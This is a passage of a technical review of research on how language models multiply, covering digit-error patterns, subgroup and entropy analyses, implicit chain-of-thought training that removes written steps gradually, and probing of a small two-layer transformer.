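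The parity result is further evidence against the noise model in the middle columns. A carry that is off by one always changes the parity of the digit, so such carries can explain at most the 7.3 percent of wrong tens digits that have the wrong parity. More noise wouldn't explain the rest, because although it would produce some carries that are off by two, which keep the parity, it would produce at least as many that are off by one.

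The comparison between addition and multiplication is not entirely fair, however. Wen and colleagues fitted their curve only to off-by-one errors, while Bolton and colleagues used the overall digit error rate. The two studies also used different models, and Bolton and colleagues did not check whether Qwen3.5-2B's addition errors follow the noise model. The fit still shows that the noise model can't account for Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication errors, but these differences could explain some of the contrast with addition.

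### How parity could survive

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Fourier features are responsible. If a model encodes a digit by its positions on several circles, noise may blur some of these positions and leave others readable. Odd and even digits are on opposite sides of a circle of period 2, while neighboring digits are only 36 degrees apart on a circle of period 10. If the circles are the same size, noise has to shift a position more than three times as far to confuse odd with even as to confuse a digit with its neighbor.

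Suppose the correct tens digit is 9, and the model has a clear signal that the digit is odd but an unclear signal about which odd digit it is. It then chooses among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so any wrong digit it picks will still be odd. Qwen3-8B made this kind of error when it answered 4858 instead of 4898, although that larger model had written out its steps.

The size of such errors could help to test the idea. On a circle of period 10, the odd digits closest to 9 are 7 and 1, so blur should favor errors of two steps (counting 0 as the digit after 9). On a circle of period 5, the odd digits closest to 9 are 3 and 5, because 9 has remainder 4 and they have remainders 3 and 0. Blur on this circle should favor errors of four steps. The published parity figures combine all even distances, so they don't distinguish between the two.

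Research on addition gives the idea some support. According to Bolton and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhou, Fu, Sharan and Jia found that MLP blocks use features with long periods to approximate the size of a sum, while attention uses features with short periods to work out remainders. Size and parity could then go wrong separately. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe designed for a circular code could read digits from a model adding three-digit numbers. But Wen and colleagues found the digits 0 and 9 far apart in the final layer of Qwen3-4B, whereas they would be neighbors on a circle of period 10. A circular code in earlier layers could still have influenced the answer.

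A model could also get the parity of the tens digit right without using circles for single digits. If the units digit is right, the parity of the tens digit depends only on the remainder when the whole product is divided by 4. For 34 × 27, the operands leave remainders of 2 and 3, which multiply to 6, so the product must leave a remainder of 2. Both 918 and 938 do, but 928 leaves 0. Heuristic neurons that respond to such remainders could therefore keep the parity right even when the model gets the digit wrong.

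The answers alone can't show which explanation is correct, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states. They propose using linear probes to check whether parity can still be read from those states when the exact digit can't, and activation patching to check whether the model uses the parity information.

### Differences between the models

The parity effect is strong in only one of the five models, Qwen3.5-2B. In the other two Qwen models, slightly more than two thirds of the wrong tens digits had the right parity, and in Llama and Gemma the share was close to chance. Multiplication accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than Qwen3.5-2B but showed a much weaker effect.

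Tokenization doesn't fully explain the difference either. Gemma, like the Qwen models, has a separate token for each digit, but it doesn't show the effect. Splitting the numbers into single digits with spaces did not produce the effect in Llama.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate for the effect to appear, because they are close to guessing on the larger products. This is plausible for three-digit by four-digit products, where Gemma got 0.8 percent right, but less convincing for two-digit by two-digit products, where it got 40 percent right. Qwen3.5-2B kept the parity of most wrong hundreds digits on problems where it got only 26.5 percent right. Something else about the Qwen models, such as their training data, may therefore matter.

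Llama's low score may also partly reflect the bare formulas in the prompt, since Naganna and colleagues got much better results from Llama models with Python code.

### The first and last digits in older models

Older models had trouble even with the last digit. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, with two correct examples before each problem. They ran every problem many times with random parts of the network switched off to measure the model's confidence in each digit. The table gives the average confidence in the correct digit for ten products of two five-digit numbers.

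| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, given all the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

These results are the opposite of what the school method would suggest, since the last digit needs only one partial product. Gambardella and colleagues think the models get the first digit by rounding, for instance by treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400.

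It is harder to explain why the correct earlier digits help with the last digit, since they aren't needed to calculate it. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that writing wrong digits changes a model's internal state in a way that makes further errors more likely. Uncertainty about the answer's length may also contribute. For 592 × 392, both Llama 2 models most often produced an end-of-text marker in the sixth place. An answer that stopped after five digits counted as a miss even if its final digit was 4.

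Much larger models now give direct answers to longer products. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, most models got over 90 percent of three-digit products right. Accuracy on four-digit products ranged from 31.5 percent for GLM-4.7 to 99.3 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, and five-digit products were out of reach. Newer models may have passed that limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives no figures for long products, but it reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems without written steps, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5.

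## Fine-tuned Gemma and Llama: outer digits right, middle digits wrong

The pretrained models in the previous sections may have failed on long products for lack of practice. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026; first version October 2024) fine-tuned (trained further) two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on products of numbers with three to five digits. The models had to answer directly.

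The models went through each training set, which had between 6,480 and 64,800 examples, 12 times. To save memory, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller number of added ones. They also put spaces between the digits so that each digit became a separate token.

After this training, the models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95 percent of the time. They got the middle digits right about 10 percent of the time, no better than picking at random. Accuracy plotted by digit position forms a U. Llama's usual grouping of three digits into one token can't be the cause, because the spaces prevented it. The last digit was now easy, although the older Llama 2 and Mistral models had a lot of trouble with it.

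### Subgroups and their quality

Deng and colleagues explain the curve with "subgroups", small sets of operand digits that are each used to predict one digit of the answer. They measure a subgroup's quality by setting all the other operand digits to zero, multiplying, and counting how often the result has the right digit in that place. The table shows the results for 48 × 39 = 1872, one of their examples, and for all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. A product below 1,000 counts as starting with 0.

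| Answer digit | Operand digits kept | Result for 48 × 39 | Quality over all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last (2) | 8 and 9 | 8 × 9 = 72, gives 2 | 100% |
| First (1) | 4 and 3 | 40 × 30 = 1200, gives 1 | 58.1% |
| Tens (7) | 8 and 3 | 8 × 30 = 240, gives 4 | 16.9% |
| Tens (7) | 4 and 9 | 40 × 9 = 360, gives 6 | 16.9% |
| Tens (7) | 8 and 9 | 8 × 9 = 72, gives 7 | 12.5% |

The last digits of the operands always determine the last digit of the answer, since everything else contributes multiples of 10. The first digits predict the thousands digit fairly well, but fail when the ignored digits raise the product past the next thousand. For 27 × 38 = 1026, they give 20 × 30 = 600, which has a 0 in the thousands place instead of a 1. No pair of digits predicts the tens digit much better than guessing. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the 8 and 9 do give the correct 7, but only because the two partial products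 they leave out, 240 and 360, add up to 600, which doesn't change the tens digit.

The proposed explanation is that a model first learns the reliable shortcuts that use the fewest operand digits. The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that favors the shortest programs consistent with the data. Early in training, two digits are enough to make good progress on the ends of the answer. The remaining errors are in the middle, and training on them moves the model towards rules that combine more digits. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn a hierarchy of such rules rather than the multiplication algorithm.

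For the middle digits, though, few steps in the hierarchy are useful. Adding a third operand digit raises the best quality for the tens digit only from 16.9 to 18.9 percent, while adding the fourth raises it to 100. The small gain from the third digit may partly explain why the middle digits are so hard to learn, and it would also make them hard for a model that was learning the column method.

The conclusion also has a problem at the top of the hierarchy. A rule that uses every operand digit and is always right gives the same answers as multiplication. Whether a model that has learned such a rule "has the algorithm" depends on how it calculates internally, which subgroup quality does not measure.

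### Subgroup entropy

Quality takes a long time to compute for long numbers, because each additional operand digit doubles the number of possible subgroups. Deng and colleagues therefore add a second measure, subgroup entropy, which is how unpredictable the answers are, in bits. A digit that is equally likely to be any of the ten has an entropy of 3.32 bits. The entropy of the whole product of two two-digit numbers is 11.12 bits.

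To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned both models on altered versions of two-digit multiplication. Multiplying every answer by 2, 4 or 8 left the entropy at 11.12 bits and changed accuracy by no more than 3.7 percentage points. Keeping only the remainder after division by 100, 50 or 10 lowered the entropy to 6.29, 5.35 and 3.03 bits, respectively. Accuracy rose by 7.1, 12.1 and 18.9 points in Gemma and by 3.8, 5.3 and 10.7 points in Llama.

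Written methods followed the same trend. Accuracy was 73.1 percent without steps and 98.3 percent with the Egyptian method of repeated doubling, which had the lowest entropy per step. That method also had the most steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

Entropy can't be a general measure of difficulty, because it depends only on the answers and not on the work needed to find them. Writing two two-digit numbers next to each other is trivial, yet it has an entropy of 12.98 bits, more than multiplying them. The remainder tasks are also easier because they drop the high digits. The remainder after division by 10, for example, needs just one partial product. The results for doubled answers don't count against a column method either, since a model that forms partial products could double each of them.

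### *Faith and Fate*

Researchers had already suspected that models get the outer digits from simple regularities. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models available between January and May 2023. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit products right and ChatGPT 55 percent, and accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger products. Later results from Baherwani and colleagues show that these figures are badly out of date.

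Dziri and colleagues asked how much a few operand digits reveal about an answer digit. If H(Y) is the entropy of the answer digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the operand digits X are known, then

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

A gain of 1 means that X determines Y, and a gain of 0 means that X gives no information about Y. For two four-digit numbers, the operands' last digits have a gain of 1 for the answer's last digit, but only 0.101 for its tens digit. Their first digits have a gain of 0.793 for the answer's first digit and 0.088 for its second. For the four digits in between, no pair of operand digits reaches 0.01. GPT-4 and the other models got the outer digits, the number of trailing zeros and the approximate size right far more often than the whole answer.

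*Faith and Fate* also examined the steps that models write out. Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph in which every node is an intermediate result, and a node's depth is the length of the chain of steps leading to it. They checked the steps written by GPT-4, after a few worked examples, and by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such steps. Near the start, almost every node was right and rested on correct earlier results, but the share of such nodes fell towards zero as the graph got deeper. The researchers concluded that the models had memorized single steps but could not combine them into a correct calculation.

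The most common mistakes were correct steps applied to earlier wrong values. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't follow its own steps, because a person who follows the school method and slips once makes the same kind of mistake. Stronger evidence comes from products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size the model had not trained on, where 82.3 percent of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the written calculation. In those cases, the model must have got at least part of the answer some other way or made a second error that cancelled the first.

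Dziri and colleagues also argued that models are almost certain to fail on problems with many steps, because if steps fail independently, the chance of getting all of them right shrinks exponentially. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that a formula based on this assumption fits newer models poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, with all three models writing out their steps.

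Their own formula assumes that small errors in attention build up over a long text and produce a wrong token only once they pass a threshold. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it matched the measured accuracy well in most cases but failed completely in one. On this view, a drop in accuracy on long problems doesn't show that a model can't combine steps. But the argument applies to written calculations and doesn't explain why direct answers get the middle digits wrong.

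### Does the curve show that models use shortcuts?

Subgroup quality is a property of multiplication, so it can be calculated without running a model. It matches the models' accuracy, which shows that they do well where simple rules exist and badly elsewhere. Most ways of learning to multiply would produce this match.

The fine-tuned models must use more than one digit from each operand to predict the product's first digit. Multiplying the operands' first digits and filling in zeros gives the right first digit for 58.1 percent of products of two-digit numbers. This method always rounds down, so other rules can do better, but the best possible rule based on those two digits reaches only 79.1 percent. The limit should be similar for longer numbers, because the information gain hardly changes with length. The fine-tuned models were above 95 percent. Using the first two digits of each operand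 would be enough for about 98 percent, as would a general estimate of the product's size, of the kind that the heuristic neurons in pretrained models seem to draw on.

The last digit can't distinguish a shortcut from the school method, because both find it by multiplying the two numbers' last digits and keeping the units digit.

A model that calculates true column values would probably learn the digits in the same order, since the ends are easier for an exact method too. Bai and colleagues saw this in small models trained on four-digit products. A model that failed and a model also trained to predict column values both learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first. The second model then worked inwards and reached 99 percent accuracy. Satariyan and colleagues trained a small model in which patching a carry changes the answer accordingly, and it also learned the outermost digits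 first and the middle two last. A model would therefore probably show a U-shaped curve partway through training, whichever method it is learning.

Models don't always learn the digits with the simplest rules first. The last digit of a sum of four numbers depends on only four operand digits, while an exact rule for the tens digit needs eight, yet the models in *Shattered Compositionality* learned the tens digit first. This is probably because knowing one operand digit doesn't help predict the last digit of a sum, so a model's predictions don't improve until it combines all four. In multiplication, one operand's last digit has an information gain of 0.223 for the last digit of the product (if it is even, for instance, the product must be even). The same study found that models multiplying a long number by a single digit did learn the last digit early, then learned the rest from the highest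 digit down.

*Shattered Compositionality* also changed the training itself, which gives better evidence than a matching curve. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each sum with a random digit from 0 to 3, the model failed to learn any of the lower digits. The same happened when they left the sums correct but stopped training the model on the thousands digit. So what a model learns early can determine what it can learn later. No one has reported the equivalent experiment for the middle digits of a long product.

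In one experiment, Deng and colleagues tried to test directly whether the models calculate. Fine-tuning on two-digit products raised accuracy on row products, such as 4 × 39, by 40.6 points in Llama and 4.1 in Gemma. Fine-tuning on row products lowered accuracy on full products by 3.7 points in Llama and 6.1 in Gemma. The researchers took this as a sign that the models don't use partial products. But training a model on one narrow task often makes it worse at others, and practice with row products doesn't teach it to add them.

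### Evidence that could tell the two apart

A better test is to change one operand digit and see which answer digits change. If a model gets the tens digit of 48 × 39 from the 8 and the 3 alone, its tens digit should stay the same when 48 becomes 58, even though the correct digit changes from 7 to 6. Bai and colleagues used such swaps to distinguish their successful model from the failing one.

The wrong digits can also help show whether a model uses a shortcut. A model using the shortcut based on 8 and 3 would write 4 in the tens place, while a model whose column value was off by one would write 6 or 8. Almost all the remaining errors of Satariyan and colleagues' model were off by one. In Qwen3.5-2B, Bolton and colleagues found instead that the wrong tens digits usually had the right parity. Neither pattern looks like a two-digit shortcut. This test works only for digits that a model has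 partly learned. The fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models get only 10 percent of middle digits right, so their middle digits may follow no rule.

The most direct evidence would come from probing and patching the column value inside the models. Deng and colleagues propose other tests, such as hiding some operand digits and revealing them gradually during training. They predict that accuracy will drop least for the outer digits and will improve for the middle digits only once the operand digits they depend on are visible. A model using an exact column method would show the same pattern.

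### The size of the training sets

The training sets were small compared with the number of possible problems. The largest had 64,800 examples, which equals 8 percent of the 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers, 0.08 percent of the 81 million products of two four-digit numbers and 0.0008 percent of the 8.1 billion products of two five-digit numbers. LoRA also restricts how much a model can change, so these models may be able to learn the middle digits much better than the poor results show.

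Training on more data can greatly improve accuracy. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to three by three or four by two digits, paired with direct answers. The model was almost perfectly accurate on new problems of those sizes, so it must have got the middle digits right too. Its accuracy dropped sharply on larger problems.

But a larger training set does not guarantee accurate multiplication. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI design, from scratch on 90 million products of up to four digits each, with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit problems. With a million examples, Satariyan and colleagues' model reached either 89 percent or 1 percent accuracy, depending on whether spaces separated the digits. Bai and colleagues trained two models on the same 80,800 examples, not many more than the largest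 set given to Gemma and Llama. One of them learned to multiply, while the other got about 1 percent right.

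## Written steps, and training that removes them gradually

Models learn multiplication much more easily when they can write out the steps. Bai and colleagues built on this by training a model with written steps, then removing them in stages until it had to answer directly. That model learned to multiply, while another with the same design and settings, trained only on operands and answers, did not.

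### What the written steps do

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on multiplication problems of various sizes, using up to 90,000 per size. When the model answered directly, its accuracy began to fall at three-digit by three-digit products, and it failed completely on larger ones. When it wrote out the long multiplication steps, it was almost perfectly accurate.

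The model did about as well, and sometimes better, when steps such as "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" were written without the words. It also kept nearly all of its accuracy when each step was replaced by a single special token, paired with a list of 20 numbers that encoded the digit and the carry. So the steps help mainly by storing intermediate results.

To check whether the model uses these results, the researchers changed one of them and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7 = 59,451, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which carries 2. When they changed this carry to 4, the model wrote 59,471, which is what the remaining steps give with a carry of 4. The model didn't always follow the change. When they altered a carry in 7967 × 1000, the next digit changed but the row product didn't, apparently because the model had learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1.

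### Do models use the row products they write?

Zhu and colleagues' model was specially trained in long multiplication. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* tested models without that training, on products of two two-digit numbers. The researchers prompted the models to write both row products, then their sum. They replaced one row product with a number off by 1 to 9 and let the model write the sum. For 34 × 27, the rows are 238 and 680. If 241 replaces 238, a model that adds the written rows gets 921, while one unaffected by the change still gets 918.

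They changed each row in a separate run and counted the model as using its rows if, in at least one run, the new sum equaled the total of the rows after the change.

| Model | Problems where the sum followed a changed row | Answers right without any change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 34.7% |

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The paper's main text attributes the figures for the three smaller models to a linear probe trained on this test's outcomes, but an appendix presents the Qwen figures as direct results.

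The paper concludes that in the remaining cases the model recalls the answer directly. This is plausible because many models can answer products this small without any steps. It would also explain why Qwen3-14B is more accurate than Qwen3-8B but follows its rows less often. But a model that tries to add the changed rows and makes a mistake also counts as ignoring them. This probably lowers the figure for Llama, which often adds its rows incorrectly.

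Using the rows seems to improve accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on its own solutions. They kept a solution if the rows added up to the written sum and the probe indicated that the model had used them, or if neither was true. They did not check whether the answer was right, yet Gemma's accuracy rose from 62.9 to 81.4 percent.

### The 2023 version: imitating hidden states

Written steps slow a model down because every token needs its own pass through the network. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, solves five-digit products about one seventh as fast with full steps as it does when answering directly. Yuntian Deng and co-authors (not the Deng who wrote the subgroup study) looked for a way to keep the benefit of the steps without writing them, which they called implicit chain of thought.

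Their first version, which Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) describe in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, uses three networks and trains them in three steps:

1. A teacher that writes out its steps supplies some of its hidden states (another name for internal states). The researchers take one state per layer, from the first layer at the start of the written steps to the last layer near their end. A student receives these states along with the problem and learns to give the answer directly.
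2. An emulator learns to predict the same states from the problem alone, because the teacher won't be available later.
3. The emulator and the student train together on problems and answers, without any written steps. At this stage they can move away from the teacher's method.

On four-digit products, GPT-2 Small solved 100 percent of validation problems with this diagonal selection of states, but only 29.9 percent with the states from the first position alone. That position holds a separator that comes before any steps, so its states can't contain results the teacher hasn't written yet.

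In the final test, GPT-2 Small got 97 percent of four-digit products right, compared with 29 percent after training on answers alone. It got only 10 percent of five-digit products right, while GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96 percent. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller model might have too few layers for all the intermediate calculations, but its 12 layers were enough with their next method.

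### The 2024 version: removing tokens from the left

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced the three networks with one. The model first learns to write the full steps and the answer. The researchers then delete tokens from the start of the steps, a few at a time, and keep training on what is left. At the end, only the problem and the answer remain.

Bai and colleagues used the same format for their small model. Without the markers that separate its parts, the full training line for 8331 × 5015 consists of the problem, the steps and the answer:

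- **Problem:** 1338 * 5105
- **Steps:** 55614 + 013380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614
- **Answer:** 56997714

The numbers in the steps are reversed too, and those in brackets are running totals.

| In the training line | In normal order | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 55614 | 41,655 | 8331 × 5 |
| 013380 | 83,310 | 8331 × 10 |
| (569421) | 124,965 | 41,655 + 83,310 |
| 0000000 | 0 | 8331 × 0 |
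| (5694210) | 124,965 | 124,965 + 0 |
| 00055614 | 41,655,000 | 8331 × 5000 |
| 56997714 | 41,779,965 | 124,965 + 41,655,000 |

Extra zeros give every row a fixed length. The steps for two four-digit numbers therefore always take 46 tokens, counting each digit, plus sign and bracket as one token. For two numbers with N digits each, the format takes 3N² + N − 6 tokens, or 246 for nine-digit numbers. Because the layout never changes, deleting a given number of tokens removes the same part of the calculation from every problem.

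Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens after each epoch (one pass through the training data):

| Tokens removed | Steps left in the training line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55614 + 013380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 8 | 3380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 16 | 421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 24 | 0000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 32 | 4210) + 00055614 |
| 40 | 055614 |
| 46 | none |

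Once the first eight tokens are gone, the model still has to write the running total 569,421, but it can no longer read the first row product, 41,655, from the text, so it has to work out that row's contribution internally. When 40 tokens are gone, it has to account for the first three rows in its answer without having written any of them. Each stage adds only a little to the model's internal work, and the remaining written steps still provide some guidance.

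Deng and colleagues spread the removal over each epoch. If an epoch has T training steps, the number of tokens removed by step t is

s(t) = 8t/T, rounded down,

until none are left. Each removal changes what the model has to predict, which can upset the training. They used two measures against this:

- **Resetting the optimizer.** The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, and it scales each adjustment using a record of earlier ones. That record becomes misleading when the task changes, so the researchers clear it after every removal.
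- **Removal smoothing.** In about 2 percent of cases, the researchers remove one or more extra tokens, so the model gets some practice at the next stage before it begins. The probability of removing o extra tokens is proportional to e⁻⁴ᵒ.

When the researchers left out either measure, accuracy on seven-digit products fell to zero and never recovered. Removing 16 tokens per epoch also failed, and removing tokens from the right worked much worse than removing them from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect that early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread the work over all the positions of the problem. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, and few positions separate them from the answer.

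Even the full method was unstable. In one experiment on nine-digit products, one run learned to multiply and another failed, though the two differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

### Results up to nine digits

Deng and colleagues trained a separate GPT-2 Small model for each problem size, using 808,000 problems, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows exact-match accuracy and speed relative to direct answers from the same model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no special training, but their prompts included five worked examples.

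| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, no steps | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small, full steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.09–0.17 |
| GPT-2 Small, 2023 version | 97% | 10% | – | – | 0.67–0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, 2024 version | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% | about 1 |
| GPT-3.5, full steps | 43% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.07–0.15 |
| GPT-4, full steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% | 0.07–0.14 |

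On nine-digit products, the 2024 version was almost as accurate as writing out every step and 11 times as fast. Without steps, GPT-4 got 4 percent of four-digit products right and none of the larger ones. MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained specifically for arithmetic, did better, getting 90 percent of five-digit products right without steps.

The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. The result for GPT-2 Small still stands out, since Baherwani and colleagues found that in July 2026 general-purpose models answering directly could not compute even five-digit products. But GPT-2 Small learned one narrow task, and each test used only numbers of the length it had trained on, so the results don't show that it could multiply numbers of other lengths.

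The method reached its limit at eleven digits, where GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps. With only some of the steps removed, the model was still more than 70 percent accurate and four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

### What the method needs

Implicit chain of thought requires a known procedure and a program that can write out its steps for every training problem. Bai and colleagues trained two models on the same problems but also gave one of them 46 tokens of correct working for each, so the comparison with ordinary training is less even than it looks. They compare the method to process supervision, in which a model gets feedback on every step of a solution, not just the final answer.

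The exact layout of the steps seems to matter less. Deng and colleagues also tried adding the row products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. With this layout, GPT-2 Small reached 95 percent accuracy on nine-digit products and again failed on eleven-digit ones.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that methods for moving reasoning into a model's intermediate states usually depend on written steps. The paper uses training in stages to help a model develop its own intermediate states.

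### Why gradual removal could help

Most of the theory concerns a simpler task called parity. The input is a list of numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at certain secret positions. A model has to discover these positions from examples. If it misses even one, the answer is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so knowing the others doesn't help it predict the answer.

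In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed how hard it is for a simplified transformer to learn to combine several inputs at once. When the model must combine r inputs from a text of m tokens, the training signal that points to the right inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/mʳ, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾. For a text of 20 tokens, that factor is 400 for combining two inputs and 64 million for combining four. Written steps avoid this growth by letting the model combine two numbers at a time.

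The middle digits of a product resemble parity in that two operand digits give almost no information about them, as Dziri and colleagues' figures show. A model trained only on answers therefore gains little from finding two of the digits it needs.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that removing the written steps in stages can preserve their advantage. Suppose the answer is the product of the numbers at eight secret positions. The written steps multiply these numbers in pairs to give four results, then two, then the answer. While all the steps are visible, the first layer learns to multiply pairs. The researchers then hide the four results, and the second layer learns to combine the ones that the first layer now calculates. In the last stage, they also hide the next two results, and the third layer learns to produce the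 answer, so no layer has to learn to combine more than two numbers at a time.

This is a plausible explanation for multiplication too, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof assumes a simplified transformer, with a fixed MLP and restricted attention, and a task that splits neatly into pairs.

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for parity with a one-layer model. The researchers also trained transformers on tasks such as keeping a running count and giving its remainder after division by a fixed number. Wide models absorbed the written steps more reliably than deep ones with the same number of parameters, which suggests that real models don't simply move each step into its own layer.

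The researchers also found that as they removed more steps, the models got worse at inputs distributed differently from the training data. This suggests that the models may have learned shortcuts that only work on familiar inputs. High accuracy after the steps are removed therefore doesn't prove that a model still follows the procedure it was taught.

Gradual removal may not always be necessary. On the same kind of task, Tsilivis and colleagues found that training on a fixed mixture of short and long written solutions could be enough. Deng and colleagues' failed runs show that removing steps too quickly can ruin training, but they don't rule out a mixture, which keeps the full steps available throughout.

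## Inside a two-layer model that multiplies exactly

GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers when researchers gradually removed its written steps, but its 12 layers make it hard to analyze. Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which this kind of training succeeds and ordinary training fails. They chose products of two four-digit numbers and a transformer with two layers, each with four attention heads. They trained it from scratch so that earlier knowledge of numbers couldn't affect the comparison.

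A network this small is easier to inspect completely. It has eight attention heads and two MLP blocks, whereas a 12-layer model the researchers also tried has 96 heads. The small size also limits the possible explanations, because information can move between positions only twice, once in each layer, before the model outputs a digit.

The model got all 1,000 products in the test set right. Its 80,800 training problems make up only 0.1 percent of the 81 million possible products, so it can't have just memorized the answers. A perfect score on 1,000 problems is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and it doesn't show whether the model can multiply longer numbers.

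### Changing one operand digit

Bai and colleagues first replaced one operand digit at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. A score is the number the model gives to a possible token before converting the scores into probabilities.

In a model that multiplies correctly, place value determines how much each operand digit affects each answer digit. Replacing the thousands digit of an operand changes the product by a multiple of 1,000, so it can't affect c₀, c₁ or c₂. Replacing the units digit can affect all eight answer digits, but not equally. Replacing a₀ with a different random digit changes the correct c₀ in 81 percent of cases. It changes the correct c₅ in about 20 percent, c₆ in about 2 percent and c₇ in about 0.2 percent, because the product rarely changes by enough to affect the highest digits.

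In the successful model, changing an operand digit shifted the scores of the answer digits it should affect, including the middle ones. In the failing model, some of these effects were missing.

Because the researchers changed the input themselves, the result shows that the answer depends on those digits. This result is almost guaranteed for a model with perfect accuracy. When 8331 becomes 8341 in 8331 × 5015, the correct c₂ changes from 9 to 1, and a model that gets both products right has to respond to the change. The experiment is more useful for diagnosing the failing model. It does not show how the successful model gets from the operand digits to the answer.

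### Reading the column value

Bai and colleagues then looked for the column value inside the model by fitting a linear probe to the second layer's state at the positions where the model predicts the answer digits. For 8331 × 5015, the probe should give 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4, from the lowest column to the highest. The University of Chicago's article for general readers, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, reports that the researchers could decode such intermediate values from the successful model but not from the failing one.

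To write the 9 in column 3, the model needs only the last digit of 49. If a probe can read the whole 49, the model has probably computed the column's full total instead of finding the last digit another way.

However, a linear probe can get surprisingly far without any multiplication. The best linear approximation to the product of two random digits is

ab ≈ 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25.

The product of two digits a and b can be approximated by the linear formula 4.5(a + b) − 20.25. This gives 15.75 for 3 × 5, which is close to 15, but 60.75 for 9 × 9, well below 81. Applied to every pair in a column, the formula accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the column sum. With three pairs, as in column 2, its typical error is about 14. A probe could therefore roughly track the column sum even if the model's state contained only the separate digits. The probe's errors have to be much smaller than 14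 to show that the model has multiplied the digits. The difference between this model and the failing one may partly reflect which digits reached the answer position.

### Storing pairs and retrieving them

Attention maps, which show how much weight each head gives to each earlier position, provide the most detailed part of the explanation. In the first layer, a head attends mainly to two digits, one from each operand, and adds the result to the internal state at the current position. When the model produces an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs it needs. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products.

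The hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, c₂, depends on six of the sixteen digit pairs. Three belong to column 2, and the other three can affect it through the carry. Each operand's digits are written in reverse, so the model reads a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃, the multiplication sign, and then b₀, b₁, b₂ and b₃. An attention head can't attend to later tokens, which limits where the model can store each pair.

| Pair | Digits | Contribution to the product | First position where a head can see both digits |
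|---|---|---|---|
| a₀b₀ | 1 × 5 | 5 | b₀ |
| a₁b₀ | 3 × 5 | 150 | b₀ |
| a₂b₀ | 3 × 5 | 1,500 | b₀ |
| a₀b₁ | 1 × 1 | 10 | b₁ |
| a₁b₁ | 3 × 1 | 300 | b₁ |
| a₀b₂ | 1 × 0 | 0 | b₂ |

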